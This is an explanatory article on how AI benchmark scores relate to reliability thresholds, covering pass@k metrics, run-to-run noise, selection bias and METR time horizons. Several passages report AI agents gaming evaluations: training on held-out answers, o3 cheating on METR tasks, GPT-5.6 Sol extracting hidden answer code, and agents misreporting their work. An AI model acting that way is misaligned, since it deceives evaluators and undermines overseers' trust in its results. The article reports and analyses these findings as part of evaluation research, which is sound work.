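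The scores therefore describe simple questions that AI models tend to get wrong, and would probably be higher on simple questions in general. If, for illustration, such prompts made up a tenth of all simple questions and GPT-6.2 Astra always answered the rest correctly, its success rate would be 99.8% instead of 97.8%, and its "every time" score would be 99.2% instead of 92.4%. The selection matters less when comparing the 18 models, because none of them was among the older models whose mistakes determined which prompts were kept. It may still have a small effect, because Kelly and colleagues also used answers from models they evaluated when they audited the prompts and chose which variant to drop from each family. The results also show that newer models still fail on some of the prompts that older ones got wrong.

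### Counting tasks at a chosen reliability level

Pass^k is awkward as a threshold because the required success rate depends on k, and few readers can work it out in their heads. A more direct approach is to choose a reliability level and count the tasks on which the system reaches it. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, call this Cover@τ, where τ (tau) is the chosen level. Cover@80%, for example, is the share of tasks that a system solves on at least 80% of attempts.

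This measure distinguishes the two systems that both average 50%. At a reliability level of 50%, the first covers every task and the second covers two-thirds. At 80%, the first covers none and the second covers a third.

Dragoi and colleagues also show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all reliability levels, with more of the weight on low levels as k increases. For pass@8, half of the weight falls on reliability levels below 8.3%. By the same calculation, half of the weight for pass^8 falls above 91.7%. Neither metric is very informative about the range in between, where many practical requirements lie.

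With enough attempts, guessing can also raise pass@k scores. One set of probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used had only 30 distinct answers. A system that picked one at random each time would have a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. A small Qwen model from 2024 solved every problem in the set at least once when given about 8,000 attempts at each, but it solved far fewer of them in at least 20% of its attempts.

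The choice of level can even reverse a ranking. Dragoi and colleagues trained that model with several methods and tested each version on unfamiliar mathematics problems. The versions trained with methods called GRPO and GSPO had almost the same average success rate, about 18%. The GRPO version covered more problems at the 20% level (22.7% to 20.3%), but the GSPO version covered more at the 80% level (15.4% to 12.0%).

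*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines an earlier measure, G-Pass@k, as the probability that at least a chosen share of k attempts succeed. This is the same as pass@k when the share is so small that one success is enough, and the same as pass^k when the share is 100%. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of that period, scored 62.2% when half of 16 attempts had to succeed and 15.6% when all 16 did.

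The two measures can disagree because a system may do well in a batch of attempts by chance. A system with a 50% success rate on every task has a Cover@75% of zero, but it has a 14% chance of succeeding on at least six of eight attempts, so its G-Pass@8 at the same level is 14%. Cover@τ avoids this problem only if the tester has accurate estimates of the success rates. With five attempts per task, a task that the system solves 70% of the time has a 53% chance of appearing to meet an 80% requirement. Tasks with success rates near the required level need many more attempts to classify reliably than tasks with rates far from it.

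### When one success is enough

A mathematician looking for a proof has little use for pass^k, because one correct proof settles the question however many attempts failed before it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude, but mathematicians don't need to know Claude's success rate to accept the theorem.

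The single success was convincing because it was checked. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released this one as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Later the same day, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independently written checker had accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had completed four checks without errors by the next day.

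A computer can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so people also had to check that this statement was the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted a formal version of the hypothesis in Lean's shared mathematics library. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version exactly.

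When answers can be checked easily and reliably, a low success rate mostly means using more computing time. A system that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300, and the check filters out the failures. Pass@k is the right measure of what a user can get from the system in this case. The same reasoning applies to attackers who can retry until something works, and to counts of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, that AI has solved at least once. A high pass@k does not make the system reliable, though. The Riemann proof, for example, doesn't show how likely the system is to prove the next conjecture someone tries.

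The check has to be more accurate when successes are rarer. Suppose a system is right on 1% of attempts and the check wrongly accepts 1% of the wrong ones. Of every 10,000 attempts, about 100 will be correct and 99 will be wrong but accepted, so about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. More attempts would produce more correct answers and more wrong ones in the same proportion.

Much of the benefit of repeated attempts disappears when there is no way to check the answers. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of Chen and colleagues' programming problems on one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem and tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the one program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Those results are from 2021, but a user who cannot recognise the right answer still faces the same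 problem.

Automatic grading of an agent's work can be far less reliable than checking a proof. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 passes by AI agents on long professional tasks. They checked whether the benchmark's own grading supported the pass, whether traceable work had produced the answer, whether the agent had reported its work truthfully, and whether five repeated runs gave similar scores. Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions.

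The other 65 answers were not necessarily wrong. Sediqin and colleagues also rejected passes that they could not regrade, and unstable results are no problem for someone who needs only one good answer. But some recorded passes scored zero when the researchers reran the benchmark's own grader on the saved work, and a user who kept the first "success" could have kept one of those.

In other work, a check exists but takes too long or comes too late. If an expert needs a day to verify a report that would take a day to write, having a hundred drafts does not help. If a customer service agent refunds the wrong order, the account has already changed by the time anyone notices, so a correct refund on the next attempt does not undo the failure.

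## How chance and selection carry a score over a threshold

A benchmark score is only an estimate of a system's success rate. When that rate is close to a threshold, an error of a point or two can put the score on the wrong side. Some of the error comes from which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, and some from chance differences between runs. People add further error when they run many tests and publish the best result.

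### Luck in the tasks and luck in the run

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a way to separate the two kinds of luck. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the system's success rate on task i is p_i. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates, has two parts:

from the run = √(average of p_i(1 − p_i) / N)

from the tasks = √(variance of the p_i / N)

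A task that the system always or never solves adds nothing to the run part. The task part is large when success rates differ widely between tasks, because a different selection could then have been much easier or harder. The total is √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the average success rate, and its square is the sum of the squares of the two parts.

For the ten invented tasks in the first section, the run part and the task part are each about 11 percentage points, and the total is about 16. Averaging five runs reduces the run part to 5 points, but the task part stays at 11 however often the tester repeats the benchmark.

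Rerunning the same tasks therefore measures only the chance variation between runs. Wang points out that some researchers still report this variation as their only measure of error. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers every time, so reruns never change their scores of 50 and 52. With a different set of 100 questions, either score could easily move by 5.

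The task part matters only when a claim covers more tasks than were tested. Both parts count for "can fix 80% of software bugs", but only the run part counts for "above 80% on these 500 problems", which concerns a fixed list. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the larger population. Benchmark designers often choose tasks because they are difficult or easy to grade, and the standard error does not include the resulting bias.

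### Sixty thousand attempts at one benchmark

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much chance changes an agent's score from run to run on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real reported problems in software projects and automated tests check the fixes. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds to make six agents. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times at each of two temperatures, which made 60,000 attempts across the six agents.

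Temperature controls the random draw of tokens, and setting it to 0 turns the draw off. The table gives each agent's average score and the standard deviation across its ten runs.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
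| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Across agents, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap typically grows with the number of runs, from about three standard deviations for ten runs to about five for a hundred. The standard deviation is therefore the better figure to apply to other tests.

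Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the six agents. The spread was larger for four of them, although ten runs are too few to show that the increases are real. The setting also cut DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, so a tester who uses it to get steadier results may be measuring a weaker system.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced how the runs diverged. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code more generally. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

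These models are much weaker than today's best, whose scores should vary less. If attempts are independent, a system that solves 95% of 500 tasks cannot have a run-to-run standard deviation above about 1 point. Luck also has a small effect compared with some other factors. Devstral-2 scored 29 points higher with one scaffold than with the other, a gap that rerunning would never have closed. Luck matters mainly when a score is within a few points of the threshold.

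### Variation on longer tasks

Scores can vary much more when a test consists of one long piece of work instead of 500 separate problems. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific jobs such as using images to estimate the distance of galaxies, for which the agent had to find and operate a specialised model. They ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four jobs. The configurations differed in the language model, the time allowed, the information provided and the instructions.

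In 42% of the combinations of configuration and job, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Wiedmann and colleagues analysed scores on the three jobs where the specialised model was better than the agent's own, counting only runs that made a genuine attempt. Among these runs, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from rerunning the same configuration. If one run of a configuration scores 10 points above average, the best guess for its next run is therefore less than 5 points above average.

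In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each run a simulated trading company ten times. They report that 94.4% of the variation in the ten-run averages reflects real differences between models. A standard formula for averages implies that the share for single runs is only about 63%. Each company started with $80,000, which is a natural threshold. About half of all runs ended below it, and only four models finished at or above it in all ten runs. One profitable run is therefore weak evidence that a model can run a profitable business.

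Averages can be much steadier than results on individual tasks, as *InfoOrgBench* showed. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran one coding agent five times, and the agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet on 16 of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that nine benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold very consistently, but that the scores were substantially less dependable on all nine. A threshold claim depends on the score, so a consistent ranking does not show that the top system is above a threshold such as 80%. The analysis could not separate luck in the run from other variation, because the leaderboards it used contain few repeated runs.

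### A 79% system and an 80% threshold

Suppose a system has a true success rate of 79% on a benchmark, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. An 80% threshold is two-thirds of a standard deviation above the true rate. If scores follow a normal distribution, which roughly fits their data, the system reaches 80% in about a quarter of its runs.

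Each run has a 74.75% chance of scoring below 80%, so the chance that at least one of n runs reaches 80% is 1 − 0.7475^n. The table compares this system with one whose true success rate is 77%.

| Runs | True rate 79%: chance that the best reaches 80% | Average best score | True rate 77%: chance that the best reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 79.0% | 2% |
| 3 | 58% | 80.3% | 7% |
| 5 | 77% | 80.7% | 11% |
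| 10 | 94.6% | 81.3% | 21% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 81.8% | 37% |

A single run can score above or below a system's true rate. A system with a true rate of 81%, for example, would fall below 80% about a quarter of the time. Picking the best run removes most underestimates, so nearly all the remaining errors are overestimates.

A developer who publishes the best of ten runs will report 81.3% on average. An outsider who then tests the same system once will get 79% on average and has a one-in-four chance of reaching 80%. This apparent decline of 2.3 points can occur even when both tests are sound and the system has not changed.

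### Choosing the best of many systems

The same thing happens when people compare systems and remember the highest score. Suppose twenty developers each test one system once and publish the result honestly. If all twenty systems have a true success rate of 79%, the highest score will average 81.8%.

Real systems differ, so the record holder is usually better than average as well as lucky. Its score tends to fall further on retesting when the competitors are closely matched. Suppose twenty systems have true success rates spread around 75% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck varies each run's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The top score will average 81.3%, and a rerun of that system will average 80.0%. If the true rates are instead spread around 77% with a standard deviation of only 1 point, the top score will average 80.4% but the rerun only 78.0%.

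A developer can produce the same effect by trying ten prompts or scaffolds and keeping the one that scores highest. Some of the gain may be real, but the published score will also include some luck, and readers usually cannot tell how much. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers run an agent once per task, and papers too rarely state how many runs a score is based on.

Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs that this makes their models seem more capable. It compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading AI company had published a result with ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which the paper calls a small difference. This suggests that the choice of benchmarks does not greatly distort overall estimates of capability. But the comparison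 would not detect a company that publishes the best of several runs, or omits one model's poor result on a benchmark that others report.

High scores may also come disproportionately from runs that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. A program's score was the chance that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one, and the original program scored 0.715.

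Only 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on using the data, for example by training on answers reserved for evaluation, but they included the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 and hardly changed the differences between the averages. Only runs that broke the rules would have crossed a threshold of 0.78. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also cite a test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found cheating in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. Counting those attempts as successes would have put the model's score well above expert level.

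Choosing the best result makes sense when the user will keep that result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded the runs that broke the rules, picked the best of three programs on one set of flights and scored it on another. The chosen program typically scored 0.008 higher than a single attempt. Because the second set played no part in the choice, the measured gain did not include the luck that helped the program win. Both sets came from the same year, however, and on flights from the following year the programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the original.

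### When one run understates what is possible

A single score can also understate an agent's ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a server fault. It argues that early warning of new capabilities requires estimating the best an agent can do, with people stepping in to clear such obstacles.

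In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for both errors at once. They gave 21 models ten attempts at every question in 16 benchmarks, then asked how well a user could do by sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Simply taking the model with the most successes on each question and averaging those success rates overstates the result, because the winning model will often have been lucky in its ten attempts.

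The expected size of this error explains when selection is most dangerous. If L equally good models each make G attempts, and σ is the standard deviation of a single attempt, the best average exceeds the true success rate by roughly:

σ × √(2 ln L / G)

The excess grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks as each model makes more attempts. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

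Fowler and colleagues corrected for it by examining how the estimate falls as the number of attempts grows and projecting where it would settle. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, the correction lowered the estimate from 50.4% to about 49%, so the apparent crossing of 50% disappeared. The average correction over all 16 benchmarks was only 0.6 points. Ten attempts are few for such a projection, so Fowler and colleagues also checked it against simulated data and a second statistical method.

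Even after the correction, the pool of models did much better than any one of them:

| How the answer is chosen | Average over 16 benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% | 40.8% |
| Best model for each question | 88.8% | 49.0% |
| One answer from every model, perfect judge picks | 91.7% | 57.4% |
| Ten answers from every model, perfect judge picks | 95.2% | 74.2% |

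According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance". The figure refers to the last row of the table, where the pool makes 82% fewer errors than the best single model, averaged over the benchmarks. This average gives a lot of weight to tests on which few errors remained. Calculated from the average scores in the table, the reduction in errors is 73%.

The last row also assumes a judge that is free and never wrong. Generating the answers would cost about 55 times as much as using the best single model. Guessing can raise the pool's score just as it raises pass@k. If 21 models each guessed at random between four options, at least one would be right on about 99.8% of questions, so the score of 100% on GPQA Diamond is not very informative.

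The gap is more meaningful for programming, where automatic tests can serve as the judge. The claim that "AI can do 70% of Terminal-Bench 2.0" would be true of this pool with a perfect judge, even though no model in it reaches 70% on its own.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Repeating the benchmark is the simplest remedy for luck in the run, since averaging n runs divides the run part of the standard error by √n. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs two agents each need before a test will detect a difference of Δ between them. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number is:

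n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. Comparing one system with a fixed threshold takes half as many, because the threshold does not vary. With σ at 1.5 points, the numbers are:

| Difference to detect | Two systems, runs of each | One system and a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 18 |
| 2 points | 9 | 5 |
| 5 points | 2 | 1 |

To show that the 79% system is below 80%, a tester should therefore plan on about 18 runs. The number needed depends on how large the difference is relative to the spread in scores. Wiedmann and colleagues found that five runs were enough, on average, to distinguish their very different configurations. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka would have needed 39 to 113 runs of each agent to confirm the small differences they saw. With three runs of each, the weaker combination scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

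Running the same tasks more times does not reduce the chance error that comes from which tasks were chosen. For the system at 79% on 500 tasks, this error is about 1 point even with unlimited runs, and halving it would take 2,000 tasks.

Comparing two systems on the same tasks removes much of that error, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. The tester subtracts one system's result from the other's on each task and averages the differences. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without this pairing. Pairing reduces the required difference to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

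Pairing works only when the threshold is itself a score on the same tasks, such as the score of an older model or of a group of people whose answers to each question are on record. It can help show that a new model has overtaken either of these, but not that it has passed a fixed number such as 80%.

A Bayesian estimate gives a probability that the success rate is above the threshold. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) start by treating every success rate on a question as equally likely, then update on the results. After c successes in n attempts, the estimated success rate for that question is (c + 1) / (n + 2), and the benchmark estimate is the average over all questions.

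The system's estimated success rate on the ten invented tasks is 54%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. This gives a probability of about 81% that the true rate is above 50% and about 1% that it is above 65%, even though one of the five runs scored 70%. These probabilities account only for chance variation between runs, because the method treats the tasks as fixed.

Hariri and colleagues tested the Bayesian estimate by ranking 11 models on competition mathematics and counting the attempts per question needed to match the ranking from all 80 attempts. On two of the four problem sets, the estimate needed about 44 and 27 attempts on average, while pass@k needed about 70 and 49. The advantage comes from dropping pass@k, and ranking by average success rate would give the same advantage, since the Bayesian estimate always puts models in the same order.

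When a score is compared with a threshold, however, the starting assumption can matter a lot. A system that answers every question correctly gets an estimate of only 67% with one attempt per question, because (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) is two-thirds, but 98.8% with 80 attempts per question.

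## Time horizons and the 50% success rate behind them

METR, the non-profit whose test of o3 found cheating, reports AI progress in *time horizons*. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which METR predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. People often leave out the rate when they repeat the figure, so "GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about two hours" becomes "GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks", which sounds as if it usually succeeds at them.

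### From human working time to a curve

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, and times them, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. About four people typically attempted each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

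METR then has the AI attempt each of the same tasks six times in a scaffold, although its March 2026 note on its statistics gives eight as the typical number. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or failure, and people review attempts that look like cheating.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as the logarithm of task length increases. The formula in METR's March note is equivalent to:

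success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR chooses h and β separately for each system to match its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

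horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is a convenient example. METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%, figures that the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on at the time. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), in minutes. Solving for the slope gives:

β = ln 4 / ln(137 / 25) ≈ 0.81

The same curve then gives a horizon for every other reliability level:

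| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |

METR published only the first two rows. The curve also predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on about 26% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. A system with a two-hour horizon should therefore sometimes succeed at tasks that take a person a full working day.

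### Why METR gives no 99% figure

The half-minute figure follows from the formula, but METR does not think its tasks can support an estimate at that level. One of the method's main researchers explains in a note on its limitations that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The original suite had about 170 tasks in total. If a system fails 1% of the time, a sample of 300 would probably include at least one failure, but only if it contains the kind of task that the system fails in actual use.

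To measure a 99% time horizon, METR would need far fewer than 1% of its tasks to be faulty. If 2% were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or the scoring, even a perfect system would score 98%, and METR would have to estimate every system's 99% horizon as zero. METR would also need many very short tasks, which are harder to design and time.

The 99% estimate also depends on the choice of curve. METR found in its March note that reasonable alternatives could double the 80% horizons of recent models. If GPT-5's 80% horizon were 50 minutes instead of 25, with the same 50% horizon, the formula would give a 99% horizon of almost five minutes, ten times the table's figure of about half a minute. That figure is therefore best read as a sign that the 99% horizon is far below two hours.

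METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability, because its 50% and 80% trends are similar. But both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not fully separate measurements. If a system improves on long tasks, the fitted curve can become shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon even if the system does no worse on short tasks.

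### What half of two-hour tasks means

A 50% success rate could mean that the system always solves half of the tasks, or that it has an even chance on each one. According to METR, the truth is in between. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

The phrase "can do two-hour tasks" describes the first group of tasks well but doesn't describe the second at all, and a user may not be able to tell in advance which group a new task belongs to.

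The thirds are rough. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long (*How to game the METR plot*), so each third contains about five at most. GPT-5 attempted each task only six times, so some of the tasks it "always" solved may have a true success rate nearer 90%.

Nguyen and Fithian looked at all the repeated attempts by 26 AI systems at METR's 228 tasks, grouping each system's attempts at the same task into a set. If each system's chance of success depended only on the length of the task, about 60% of the sets would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so most of the uncertainty in a time horizon comes from which tasks are in the suite.

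The "two hours" refers to human working time, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because the people it times have no previous experience with the project. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

A time horizon applies mainly to software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR used the same method in other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A horizon also doesn't show which tasks an employer should delegate. According to METR's limitations note, some work is worth automating only with a success rate of at least 98%, because failures are costly and hard to spot.

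### How uncertain one system's horizon is

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To get the interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of the original task families, tasks and attempts, in which some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

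If the lower half of the interval is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, about a third of the redrawn suites would have put Opus 4.5 below four hours, even though headlines could have announced that AI had passed that level. The researcher who wrote the limitations note had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, but the researcher still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

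Changing the task suite can also move a system's estimated horizon across a threshold. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and replaced the software that runs them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The new estimate put it past three hours about five months after its release, much as the new El Niño index reclassified past events. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, which is a good reason to quote the interval along with the estimate.

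The larger suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But newer models soon reached the longest tasks, where METR had little data. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

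Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

### How the choice of curve moves the figures

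METR's March 2026 note followed the discovery of a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by making every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered some of them by up to 20%. The note then examines other choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. For recent models, the main effects were:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
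|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | Lower for many models |
| Count no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |

The logistic curve's effect on the horizon estimates comes largely from easy tasks. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled,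 to more than two hours.

A similar problem affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. According to *How to game the METR plot*, it succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. There were only six tasks between two and four hours, but the model solved none of them, and those failures lowered the entire fitted success curve.

METR estimates that 80% of the experts' guesses at task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length, so the tasks that appear longest will include many whose lengths are overestimated. The best of many scores is too high for a similar reason. The size of the correction for these errors is very uncertain, because METR had to add more error to the data, see how the horizons changed, and extrapolate back to zero error.

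Most of these changes leave the estimates inside METR's published intervals. They matter much more for a claim that a system has passed a particular number of hours, because switching to another defensible curve can move the system's estimated horizon by a third. The changes also tend to bring the 50% and 80% horizons closer together, so METR's standard curve may exaggerate how much shorter a system's horizon is at an 80% success rate.

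### Two reanalyses of METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They instead used a spline, a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, and required only that longer tasks never be easier on average. One version also used item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of each METR task and the ability of each AI system at the same time.

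Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system whose time horizon had just passed 4 minutes was already close to passing 15 minutes.

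Nguyen and Fithian tested their approach by predicting results on families of tasks they had left out when fitting the curve. Both of their versions did better than a slightly improved form of METR's curve on all 12 accuracy measures. The estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's intervals. Today's leading models are far beyond the flat region, so that region matters mostly for dating past crossings. But nobody knows whether there is another flat region among much longer tasks, where a small improvement would look like a large jump.

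*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) examined the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The problem would be larger if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. A bias as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

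METR also ignores people who fail a task, although a failure after three hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. Counting these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The March note's correction for errors in task lengths lowers the estimates, so it isn't clear whether METR's 50% horizons are too high or too low overall.

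### The November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer tasks and released the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a report by The Information, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months.

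Neither that headline nor the passage about GPT-6 Astra gives the success rate. METR's headline figures are 50% horizons, so the week is presumably a 50% horizon too. The 80% horizon would be much shorter. For GPT-5 it was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 roughly a tenth. If the ratio for GPT-6 Astra is in that range, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about four to seven hours. "AI can finish half a day's to a day's work four times out of five" would then describe the same results.

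METR can measure longer time horizons with the longer suite, but most of the suite's human times are estimates. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Paying several professionals to spend a week on each task would be expensive, and many of them would fail.

The update also includes tasks that require judgement, which an automatic scorer cannot mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar".

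There are too few of these tasks to show how fast judgement is improving or how large the gap is. They do mean that the week-long horizon applies only to work whose result can be checked. Choosing a research direction may take a person a week and still not be that kind of work. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

### Is the trend more reliable than the individual figures?

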